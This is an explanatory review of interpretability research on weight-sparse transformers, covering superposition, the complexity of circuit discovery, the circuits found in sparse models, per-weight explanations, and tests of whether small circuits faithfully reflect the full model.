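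Suppose a network has to pass on five features unchanged using only two numbers. It can point the features at the corners of a regular pentagon, as toy models learn to do. The effective weight from one feature to another is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a feature and itself, 0.31 for neighbours, and −0.81 for the rest. The task needs five connections, but the network has 25. If one neighbour of an inactive feature is active, the feature receives 0.31. The network can remove this error by subtracting 0.31 from every output and setting negative results to zero. But if both neighbours are active, the feature receives 0.62, and 0.31 remains after the subtraction.

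Olah and colleagues trained a larger version of the model, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, twice from different random starts. The real weights were positive both times, while the interference weights in the two models were unrelated. This suggests that interference is mostly noise. However, they found no simple way to remove it from a network that computes something more complicated, because real and interference weights can be the same size. The direct test is to remove each weight and see whether the loss rises, but ten million features have 10¹⁴ possible connections, which is too many to test one by one.

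Turner and colleagues ran a version of this test on their one-layer model. The model has 2.9 million weights, which expand to about 331 million when each pair of tokens, positions, features and outputs that can interact gets its own edge. For the token "IN", the largest weight on the direct path to the output favours "utions" as the next token. Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this weight can only make predictions worse, but it has little effect in practice because other parts of the model counteract it. A researcher who kept the largest weights would still include this edge in the circuit.

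They then ranked all the weights by their estimated effect on the model's predictions and removed the weakest first. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, the usual unit of loss. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07, which lowers the probability of the right token by about 7%. Each of those 280 million weights had an estimated effect of less than a billionth of a nat.

Some of the weak weights are useful. In a random sample, removing a weight made the predictions worse on average in 48% of cases. Even a perfect filter that kept every helpful weight would leave tens of millions, more weights than the original model has. Turner and colleagues suspect that choosing different features would give a sparser graph, and that better filtering of this graph would not help much.

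Theoretical work explains why a network might tolerate interference between features, since doing so lets it compute more features than it has neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a one-layer network that computes the logical AND of every pair of its inputs with fewer neurons than there are pairs (100 inputs form 4,950 pairs). Such a design works if few features are active at once. For example, if every feature has a random direction in 2,048 dimensions, any two directions typically overlap by about 0.02, and k active features together produce noise of about √(k/2,048) on any other feature. For a signal of 1, the noise is about 0.1 with 20 active features and 0.5 with 500. The same weak edges can therefore be harmless on most inputs but cause errors on an input that activates unusually many features.

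### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how the computation needed to find a circuit grows with the size of the problem, in networks made only of MLP layers. It defines a circuit as a set of neurons that gives the same output as the full network when the other neurons are removed, either on one input or, in a harder version of the problem, on every possible input.

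Most of the problems they study are at least NP-hard. This means no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows no faster than a power of the network's size, unless a widely believed mathematical conjecture is false. The table gives the results for a single input.

| Problem | Difficulty | Does it help if the circuit or set is small? |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | No |
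| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | No |
| Find at most u neurons whose patching gives the output of another input | NP-complete | No |
| Decide whether the output survives every removal of up to k neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | Yes |
| Find a circuit and one neuron it can't do without | Polynomial time | Not needed |

The first row shows that a small circuit can still be hard to find. The obvious method is to try every set of u neurons, which means about 2 × 10³⁹ sets for a circuit of 12 neurons in a network of 10,000. A better algorithm would have a running time that rises steeply only with the size of the circuit, such as 2¹² × 10,000, or about 41 million steps. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists if another standard conjecture is true. Their result holds even if the network is shallow or its weights are small, and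 they also rule out several kinds of approximate answer.

One of their proofs shows that a sparse network can still be hard to search, though they did not study limits on the number of connections per neuron. The proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether a social network contains k people who all know each other. They build a neural network with one input neuron, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each pair of acquaintances, and an output neuron. A pair's neuron is active only if both people's neurons are. The output neuron is active if at least k(k − 1)/2 of the pair neurons are. For k = 4, a circuit of 12 neurons (the input, four people, six pairs and the output) exists exactly when four people all know each other, so finding the circuit is as hard as finding the group.

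This network has fewer than three nonzero weights per neuron on average, so sparsity alone doesn't make the smallest circuit easy to find. However, its input neuron connects to the neuron for every person, and its output neuron connects to the neuron for every pair, so these results don't rule out that a strict limit on each neuron's connections might help.

The fourth row is more encouraging for sparse models. Once a researcher has a set of 12 neurons, there are only 4,096 subsets to remove, however large the rest of the network is. This makes it practical to test a small circuit for hidden backups among its own parts. Extending this result from one input to all possible inputs requires the network to have few input neurons as well.

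The last row describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. One can find such a circuit by removing neurons in any order until the output changes, then putting the last one back. The resulting circuit works and contains at least one necessary neuron, but any number of the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is suited to problems of this kind, which would explain why it finds useful circuits that aren't the smallest.

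These results are about the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyze. For example, if a network contains many working circuits, a search is more likely to find one, although the circuits may support competing explanations. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but they think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

### Limits of counting edges

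A sparser graph may need many more nodes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes ordinary networks as compressed simulations of larger, sparser ones. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit on this compression. For a broad class of problems, computing m features in superposition requires at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m weights. Ignoring unknown constant factors, a million features need at least about 3,700 neurons and 14 million weights. If the same number of weights were spread over a million neurons, one per feature, each neuron would have an average of 14 weights instead of about 3,700. Each neuron would be much easier to read, but there would be far more of them. The bound gives only minimums, so it doesn't guarantee that either network exists.

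A small circuit may also be hard to understand. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy" for interpretability. Suppose a node's value starts at 0, increases by 3 if the subject is plural, and increases by 1 if the sentence is a question. The result is 0, 1, 3 or 4, so a later node could recover both facts through a single edge. Using a separate node and edge for each fact would make the circuit larger but easier to explain. A search that minimizes only the number of nodes or edges would select the single-node version.

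A dense graph can also be sparse on any one input, because an inactive neuron passes nothing on. If 100 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer are active, the 1.8 × 10¹³ routes from the first example fall to 10⁸. Attribution graphs, which show the features and connections behind a model's answer to a single prompt, use this sparsity. Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying such graphs. But another prompt will activate other features, and connections that were irrelevant before may matter. Gao and colleagues contrast these single-prompt graphs with their own circuits, which are meant to hold across inputs. The argument for zero weights is therefore weaker when the aim is to explain one answer than when it is to describe the model in general.

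Counting also can't show whether a search has found the mechanism the model relies on. Suppose a sparse model has two separate routes to the right answer. One has two edges and adds 1 to the right token's score, and the other has four edges and adds 3. A search for the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss may keep only the two-edge route, especially if it can scale up the final scores afterwards, as the procedure for weight-sparse models allows. The resulting circuit gives the right answers but leaves out the route that contributes three-quarters of the score.

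## What circuits appear in models trained with most weights at zero?

If the arguments for sparser graphs are right, a model with few nonzero weights should have circuits that people can read. Gao and colleagues tested this by training such models. On simple Python tasks, the circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with similar overall accuracy. But a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar ability, and the models they trained are far smaller than the ones companies deploy.

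### Training with a limited number of weights

The models have the same basic design as GPT-2. Two OpenAI language models generated the Python training data, which consists of 10 billion tokens of simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens of code closer to ordinary Python. Gao and colleagues hoped the simple code would make interesting circuits appear in small models, but they didn't test how much it mattered.

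Each training step updates every weight with AdamW, then keeps a fixed share of the weights in each matrix, those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if two weights are kept in a matrix containing 0.9, −0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it becomes 0.9, −0.6, 0 and 0. Weights at zero still get gradients, so they can return if an update makes them larger than a weight that was kept. An extra rule leaves each neuron and attention channel at least four nonzero weights, to stop too many of them from going dead. This rule made the model's predictions worse, and the researchers aren't sure they would use it again.

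Training starts with all the weights and removes them gradually, usually over the first half of the run. The learning rate rises in proportion to 1/√L0, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights, so it is ten times as high when a hundredth of the weights are left. Without this adjustment, removing the weights gradually brought no benefit. Gao and colleagues also tried choosing which weights to keep with the hard concrete method of Louizos and colleagues, but it gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

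In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a neuron in these networks has a few dozen connections, whereas one in a dense network has thousands.

The models also have some activation sparsity, because all but the largest quarter of the values at each set of nodes become zero. A moderate amount improved the trade-off between circuit size and prediction quality, but too much made it worse. The small circuits therefore don't come from weight sparsity alone, although weight sparsity by itself also concentrates the residual stream's activity in fewer channels.

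One part of the model stays dense, a table that adds a score to every possible next token based only on the current token. This way, the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, while the rest of the model may have only a million nonzero weights. Each entry is still simple to interpret, because it is the score that one current token adds to one possible next token.

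### How much smaller the circuits are

In each of the 20 test tasks, the model must choose between two continuations. In one task it chooses whether to close a list with one bracket or two, in another whether to continue a loop's first line with "in" or a colon, and in another whether to open a file for reading or writing, based on the file's name. For each task, learned masks are used to search for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15.

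Gao and colleagues then count the edges in each circuit and take the geometric mean across tasks. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505. Using the geometric mean prevents one huge circuit from dominating the result, but some circuits can be very large even when the mean is modest.

The 16-fold difference comes from comparing one sparse and one dense model with about the same pretraining loss, and it was similar across a wide range of target losses. Part of the difference comes from counting edges, because a dense circuit has many more edges than a sparse one with the same nodes, even if most of those edges do nothing useful. Counting nodes avoids this problem. Drori (2026) did this in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on three English-language tasks, and still found smaller circuits in the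 sparse models on two of them, with mixed results on the third.

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions. Gao and colleagues varied the number of nonzero weights from 0.9 million to 14.8 million and the total from roughly 10 million to a billion.

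If the number of nonzero weights stays the same, a wider model has fewer of them per neuron and more possible ways to place them. For example, specifying which million weights are nonzero takes about 4.7 million bits in a model with 10 million weights, and about 11.4 million bits in a model with a billion. The pattern of connections can therefore store more of what the wider model learns.

Training for longer, on more data, improved the model's predictions but generally made its circuits larger.

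Gao and colleagues also tested simplicity a second way, by replacing each node in a circuit with a switch between two values and measuring how much worse the circuit did. If the circuit still works, a person has to explain only when each node is on, not how strongly. The results were noisy, but wider models generally did better on this test, as they had on circuit size. More nonzero weights also helped, although they had made circuits larger. A model with very few nonzero weights may compensate by packing more information into the strength of each signal, which counting edges doesn't measure.

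### Closing a string

The researchers examined three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose tasks that looked simple, so these circuits are probably easier to understand than most. The average circuits in their scaling experiments have hundreds or thousands of edges.

The smallest of the three is the circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark. The tokenizer joins an opening parenthesis to the quote that follows it, so the model sees one token for a parenthesis with a double quote and another for a parenthesis with a single quote. The circuit works as follows:

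1. The embeddings of the two tokens mark two different channels of the residual stream, 207 for the double quote and 205 for the single one.
2. In the first MLP layer, neuron 863 reads channel 207 and detects double quotes, while neuron 2790 reads channel 205 and detects single quotes.
3. Both neurons write to channels 985 and 460. Channel 985 is positive for either kind of quote. Channel 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
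4. In layer 10, an attention head uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value. Its query is roughly constant, so the last token attends to the opening quote and copies its type.
5. The head writes the type to channel 83, which determines the closing quote.

If d is the output of the double-quote neuron and s is the output of the single-quote neuron, step 3 amounts to computing d + s and d − s. The head uses the sum to find where the string began and the difference to determine which quote to use, so two neurons are enough for both.

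Of the circuit's nine edges, two go into the neurons, four come out of them, two go into the attention head and one comes out of it. Its 12 nodes include channels 985 and 460 twice, once where the neurons write to them and once where the head reads from them.

This account is much more detailed than the one for IOI in GPT-2 small. The 26 heads in that circuit contain about 5.1 million weights, or about 197,000 each, and the explanation covers what the heads do but not the individual weights. IOI is a harder task and GPT-2 small is a more general model, so the difference in detail isn't all due to sparsity.

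The constant query in step 4 is a simplification. To test it, Gao and colleagues fixed the query at one value over the whole pretraining distribution. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting the query to zero. A constant value therefore keeps most of the query's benefit, but on some text the variation in the query matters a little.

They also checked the head's output to channel 83 across all kinds of Python code outside the task. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers picked this example because it was unusually clean, and other nodes in their circuits respond to several unrelated things.

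### Counting brackets

In the next task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested. A flat list such as [5, 3, 11 needs one closing bracket, while a list inside another list, such as [[5, 3, needs two.

The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels of the residual stream. In layer 2, an attention head sums these channels into one of its value channels, which acts as an "open bracket detector". The head's query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to every earlier token. Its output is the detector's average over the text so far, which the model uses as the nesting depth.

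A head in layer 4 turns this average into a yes-or-no answer. It has an attention sink, a learned constant that takes attention away from the real tokens. A token with match score a gets a share eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ) of the attention if the sink has score b. With b at 10, a score of 5 gives the token 0.7% and a score of 15 gives it 99.3%. The head uses the depth as its query, so a small depth leaves almost all the attention on the sink, while a larger depth moves it to the real tokens. The head's output then makes the model close two lists.

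This explanation predicts two kinds of mistakes, because an average is a poor way to count. Suppose the detector is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 at every other token, and the model closes two lists when the average is above 0.07 and one otherwise. After 20 tokens, a flat list has an average of 1/20 = 0.05 and a nested list has 2/20 = 0.10, so the model gets both right. But an earlier comment with an unmatched bracket could raise the flat list's average to 2/25 = 0.08 after 25 tokens, and the model would close two lists when only one is open. In a long nested list, the average falls to 2/40 = 0.05 after 40 tokens, so the model would close only one list when two are open.

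Both predictions were correct. Gao and colleagues put a comment containing an extra opening bracket before a flat list, and the model closed two lists. They also tested nested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the depth signal and the model's confidence weakened together, until the full, unpruned model gave the wrong answer. These tests are stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score because the explanation predicted behaviour on inputs that the circuit search did not use.

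Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists, so the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse training. The dense models may still use a different circuit, since other mechanisms that average over the text could fail in the same way. Some general evidence also suggests that the two kinds of models behave alike. They mostly predict the same tokens poorly, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starts.

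The researchers did some manual editing to get the circuit into this form. An attention layer between the two main heads also writes to the depth channel, and its output closely follows the first head's. The researchers removed this layer's contribution and scaled up the first head's to compensate. To check that the layer's contribution was redundant, they replaced it in the full model with a linear function of the first head's. This raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting it, so the contribution is mostly but not completely redundant. They warn that careless rescaling of nodes can hide superposition.

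### Remembering the type of a variable

In the third task, the model must use a variable's type to predict what follows its name. If a program begins with "current = set()", a later "current" should be followed by ".add", which adds an item to a set. If "current" starts as an empty string instead, it should be followed by "+=", which adds text to the end of the string.

The model appears to do this in two steps. First, a head in layer 4 copies the name "current" into the position of the "set()" token, which then holds both the name and the type. Second, when "current" appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query to find that earlier position and copies the type from it.

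The previous-token and induction heads in GPT-2 small work similarly, by attaching information to a nearby token so that a later head can search for it. Gao and colleagues describe the sparse model's circuit down to single channels, four for queries and keys and three for values. They call this a partial explanation, and it is less complete than the account of quotation marks.

### Which circuits can be found without a task?

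In all three investigations, the researchers began by choosing a task. To understand a whole model, they would ideally start from a neuron and follow its connections without knowing in advance what to look for. How hard this is depends on how many edges the neuron has, including those that the circuit doesn't use.

| Circuit | Edges in the explanation | Total edges of its components | Could it be found without task data? |
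|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 9 | 41 | The researchers are optimistic |
| Bracket counting | 4 in the simplified version | 283, plus 1,217 in parts left out | Probably difficult |
| Variable type | Not given | 100 | Possibly difficult |

The last column contains judgements, since Gao and colleagues didn't try to trace any of the circuits this way. The drawing of the bracket circuit has seven nodes and four edges, but it leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that contribute to the task. Someone starting from the weights would have to sort through 1,500 edges to find the four in the drawing.

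### Explaining one weight at a time

A different approach is to ask what each weight does across all of the training data. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated this with a language model that writes descriptions of when a weight matters. For each nonzero weight they tested, the procedure is:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
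2. Show these tokens and the text around them to the language model, and ask for a short Python function that picks out such places. Repeat this to get 100 candidates.
3. Restore the weight only where a function is true, and measure how much of the damage this repairs.
4. Restore it only where the function is false, and measure the repair again.
5. Keep the best function and test it on new text.

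Let L₀ be the normal loss, L the loss without the weight, and L_f the loss with the weight restored only where function f is true. The share of the damage repaired in step 3, called recovery, is

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L − L₀).

Applying the same formula where f is false gives the inverse. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a weight passes if it scores at least 0.75. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only where f is true lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where f is false lowers the loss to 2.009, the inverse is 0.1, so the score is 0.9.

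The function must be true for no more than half of the tokens. Otherwise, a function that is always true would get a perfect score without explaining anything. A function that picks half of the tokens at random would score about 0.5, well below the pass mark.

Removing one particular weight everywhere in Gao and colleagues' model raises the loss by 0.00042 nats, a large effect for a single weight. The weight matters almost only at the words "import" and "from", and restoring it at those words undoes the entire increase.

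Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the method to samples of MLP weights from four models. Two of the models, a sparse one and a dense one with the same architecture, came from Drori's replication. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column uses ten more samples of text and counts only weights that pass reliably.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
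|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an ICML 2026 abstract of the same work, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, matching the middle column. The stricter test lowers all the numbers but greatly increases the difference between sparse and dense models.

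Part of this difference comes from the size of the effects. Dense models have hardly any weights whose removal raises the loss by 0.0001 nats or more, and effects far below that are hard to separate from noise. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with effects above 0.0001 nats passed the strict test. A weight in a dense model may therefore have a simple role and still score low, because its effect is too small to detect or because it shares the role with other weights. This is still a reason to use sparse models, since researchers can study a single weight only if its effect is measurable.

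Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they count every zero weight as explained. About 99% of the weights are zero, so this would be true even if no one understood any of the nonzero weights. The share of nonzero weights that pass reliably is a more useful measure. It is 15% in the best model, which leaves 85% without a reliable description.

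The method probably misses some simple roles. The functions can use only up to eight tokens on either side, and most use only the current token. One weight connected with the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when its functions could use only the current token, because the same quote can open or close a string. Its score rose to 0.83 when they could also use the previous eight tokens. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

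The two weights through which the quotation-mark circuit enters its neurons both scored close to 1. But some other input weights of the same neurons scored much lower, including one at 0.34 and one at zero. Understanding a neuron's part in one task therefore doesn't mean understanding all its inputs.

Single weights can also show details that a neuron's overall activity does not. One neuron in Drori's sparse model appears to detect verbs of speaking, such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the largest effects. Six raise the neuron's activity on verbs of speaking, three lower it on verbs of thinking such as "believed", and seven respond to punctuation. One of the other four responds to "would" and "could". Some of the 20 didn't pass the test individually, and the remaining 66 weights had effects too small to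 measure.

Even a perfect score wouldn't fully explain a weight, because the functions describe when it matters and not what it contributes.

### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models take a lot of compute mainly because graphics processors aren't designed for them. These chips are fast at multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and a matrix with scattered zeros doesn't fit into such blocks. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a chip that treats the matrix as dense does 1,000 multiplications for every useful one. Skipping the zeros avoids this waste but requires using slower parts of the chip. Gao and colleagues note that an Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its specialised matrix units, but only about 60 trillion on the rest of the chip.

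Training also takes extra compute and memory. Every weight needs a gradient, including those at zero, because some of them may be brought back. AdamW also stores running averages for every weight. Some neurons stop working during training, which wastes the compute already spent on them. Better software could reduce this overhead, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised hardware could not make this kind of sparse model as efficient as a dense one, since routing individual weights around a chip takes extra space.

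They therefore don't expect anyone to train the most capable models this way. Their longer-term aim is a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Such a model might reveal patterns that also occur in larger dense models. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* lists 0.4 billion parameters, including the zeros, for the sparse model with the bracket and variable circuits. GPT-3 has 175 billion.

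Besides compute, interpretability is an obstacle to building larger models. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Gao and colleagues still describe it as a challenge to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the same limit. Some concepts in the existing models are already spread over several nodes that also do other things, especially on harder tasks. Wider models might separate these concepts, but a small amount of overlap may be useful to the network.

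One way to avoid these drawbacks is to make only part of a model sparse. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) does this to attention in already trained models, and reports that attention can become orders of magnitude sparser. This limits which tokens exchange information but leaves the weights dense, so a researcher would have fewer connections between positions to trace but would still have to interpret dense neurons at each position. OpenAI is also exploring ways to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models.

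Larger sparse models may also need automated explanations, because their circuits for complex behaviour would be too large to study by hand. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the more basic risk that capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description, however few weights they use.

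## Do the small circuits of weight-sparse models show what the model does?

The circuits in weight-sparse models are small enough to read, but reading one is only useful if the full model works the same way. Gao and colleagues support their circuits with two tests. When they hold every node outside a circuit at its mean activation, the model still does the task. When they ablate only the circuit, performance collapses. A later replication found small circuits that do a task differently from the full model, and these tests can miss that difference.

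### The defence of mean ablation

Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits fail full causal scrubbing. Swapping node values that supposedly mean the same thing works on some tasks but not others. In early experiments, giving the supposedly irrelevant nodes random values from ordinary text was also a much harder test than mean ablation.

Redwood Research had objected that mean ablation can push a model into states it never normally reaches, affect performance unpredictably, and remove variation the model may need. Gao and colleagues argue that it is still reasonable. They expect unnatural states to harm performance much more often than they help, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. To address the lost variation, they point to their second test, in which the model performs poorly without the circuit, though it should still perform well if it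 relied mainly on the variation that mean ablation removes.

The first reply is unconvincing because the ablated nodes aren't chosen at random. A mask search tries many combinations and keeps the ones with the lowest loss, so it can find the rare cases where an unnatural state helps. The second reply shows that the circuit's nodes matter to the model, but they could still do something different in the model than in the circuit.

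### The replication

Drori, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, trained two-layer models on two billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, and in the other three between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights were nonzero. The models had three tasks:

| Task | Example | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "when leo ran to the beach," | "he" |
| Simplified IOI | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | "him" |
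| Question marks | "why do you want that key" | "?" |

Gao and colleagues' main result mostly held on these tasks. The exception was the question-mark task, where only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and by a smaller margin. The models also did not all have the same number of nonzero weights.

Drori counted nodes instead of edges, and set ablated nodes to zero instead of to their means because zeros usually gave much smaller circuits. A commenter on Drori's post had generally found that means gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thinks means might have given more faithful circuits, but the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes instead of about ten. Some of the failures below may therefore be less common with Gao and colleagues' exact procedure.

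### A circuit for a nonsense task

To test how much the search can achieve by itself, Drori changed the right answers on the pronoun task to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, so "when leo went to the woods," should be followed by "is". Nothing in the training stories would teach a model to do this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the required word. The real pronoun task needed about ten nodes for a similar loss.

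The nonsense task needed three times as many nodes, which is somewhat reassuring. But 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and someone who saw only its size and loss might conclude that the model had learned the nonsense rule. The task uses the gender associated with each name, which the model has learned, so the mask mainly has to connect this information to the wrong words.

The search also has a very large number of possible circuits to choose from. A two-layer model with a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide has 8,192 nodes just at the points where its blocks read from or write to the stream. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 30 of these nodes, while the task only requires a circuit to pick the right one of two words for each of ten names.

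Drori cites earlier studies in which masks did well on image tasks even though the network's weights were random. People disagree about what this shows. One commenter argued that we could still learn something about a real screw's purpose from its shape, even though we could also find a usable screw by searching through enough random pieces of metal. The commenter also took the results as an example of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a random network contains small subnetworks that can match the full network's accuracy after training, but accepted Drori's correction that the subnetworks in the cited results were not trained.

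The screw argument doesn't depend on that hypothesis, and it is partly right. Since a mask can work on a random network, a low loss isn't enough to show that a mask on a trained network is meaningful, though it may be. Researchers also need a control. Cao and colleagues used one when they ran their search on an untrained BERT. Drori's nonsense task is another, which measures circuit size instead of accuracy. In both cases, the search does better when the model has learned the task, but still does surprisingly well when it hasn't.

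### Right answers by another route

On the real pronoun task, all the attention nodes in Drori's circuit belong to a single head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last word to the name. In the circuit it has no query or key nodes, so it attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

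For example, suppose the value is 8 at the name and 0 at seven other tokens. A head that gives the name 90% of its attention outputs 7.2, while one that attends equally to all eight tokens outputs 1. Both outputs are positive, so the weaker one can still favour the right pronoun. But the circuit leaves out how the model finds the name, which is an important part of the computation.

Individual nodes can also change their roles. Drori compared the activations of three nodes in the circuits with those of the same nodes in the full model:

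| Task | In the circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| IOI | At the last word, positive if the first name is female and negative if it is male | At the last word, unrelated to the first name |
| Question marks | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | At the last word, doesn't distinguish questions from statements |

The first change is the mildest, because the node's value is higher for male names than for female ones in both the circuit and the full model. In the other two, the nodes carry the information that determines the answer in the circuit, but in the full model they don't contain it at the point where the model needs it. Anyone who labelled these nodes from their behaviour in the circuit would explain the model incorrectly.

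The clearest test was on new inputs. Drori searched for IOI circuits using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. In those sentences, choosing the pronoun that matches the first name always gives the same answer as choosing the opposite of the pronoun that matches the second. But in "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", where both names are male in the training stories, the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

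The full model in this test has a stream 3,072 numbers wide. It was right on 89% of opposite-gender sentences and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must mostly use the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts and data orders, and kept the 77 circuits that reached a loss below 0.15. On same-gender sentences, many of these gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero, as a circuit using the second rule would.

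The second rule may exist in the model as a minor route, which could also explain why the model does slightly worse on same-gender sentences. In that case, the search found a route the model does use but missed the one that usually determines the answer. Adding same-gender sentences to the search would rule out this mistake, but researchers won't always know which alternative rules to test. The search's random starting point also matters more here than it did for Edge Pruning, because circuits that score equally well on the original sentences behave in opposite ways on new ones.

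### Amplifying a weak signal

Part of the problem comes from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before it enters each component. Removing most nodes makes the stream's values smaller, so the model divides them by a smaller number, and the contributions of the remaining nodes become stronger.

Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the right word, giving a signal of 10, and the whole stream has size 50. After normalisation, the signal is 10/50 = 0.2. If a circuit keeps ten of these nodes and almost nothing else, so that the signal is 1 and the stream has size 2, the normalised signal is 1/2 = 0.5. This is stronger than in the full model, even though the circuit has only a tenth of the nodes that produce the signal. The rescaling of the final logits in Gao and colleagues' procedure can amplify a weak signal in a similar way.

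Drori closed this loophole by recording the scale that the full model uses on each input and applying it to the circuit. In the example, this would make the circuit's signal 1/50 = 0.02, a tenth of the original. With the scale fixed this way, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, as expected.

The effect on new inputs was less clear. Fixing the scales improved the width-3,072 model's circuits on same-gender sentences but made the width-1,024 model's circuits worse. This surprised Drori, who suspects that luck may have played a part, because all 100 runs for each model used the same tuned settings. Drori still considers fixing the scales the right choice, but it isn't enough to make the circuits faithful.

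### Removing parts that cancel out

A commenter who works on splitting a model's weights into simpler parts gave a more general explanation. In a large graph, many parts have substantial effects, and a search can find a set of them to remove whose effects cancel out. The remaining circuit then gives the right answer, even though the removed parts matter to the model.

Suppose the circuit adds 1 to the right word's score, while two parts outside it add 4 and −4. Removing both parts leaves the score at 1, so the circuit seems to explain the behaviour. But removing only the part that adds 4 lowers the score to −3. On another sentence, the two parts may not cancel, and then an explanation that leaves them out will fail.

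The proposed remedy is to test a circuit against many choices of what to remove. The researcher chooses the parts to keep, and each of the other parts can be on or off. A random test sets them by chance, while an adversarial test uses a second optimisation to search for the choice that makes the circuit perform worst. In the example, the adversarial test would remove only the part that adds 4. The circuit must include both parts to match the full model under every choice. The commenter says this approach also makes it unnecessary to fix the normalisation scales.

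In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a dense four-layer language model whose weight matrices they had split into thousands of simple pieces, called subcomponents. Given "The princess lost", the full model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction with and without an adversary. The table shows the probability of "her" when they ablate the other subcomponents in three ways.

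| Circuit | Rest fully ablated | Rest ablated by random amounts | Rest ablated by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents, found without an adversary | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents, found with an adversary | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents match almost exactly the strongest parts of the two main pathways in the larger circuit, so they aren't an artefact of the search. One pathway carries the information that "princess" is female to the next word, and the other makes a pronoun more likely after the verb "lost". The six subcomponents also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But the small circuit lacks everything that suppresses other possible words. It should also be treated with caution because its predictions are more confident than the full model's.

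Random ablation was not enough in this case, since a circuit of 14 subcomponents found with it also fell below 0.0005 under attack. When many parts lie outside the circuit, the effects of removing them at random partly average out, but an adversary can combine the most harmful removals. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that any search that learns masks without an adversary is likely to have the same problem, and this would affect much of the research on circuits. Their evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model, and they didn't test weight-sparse models.

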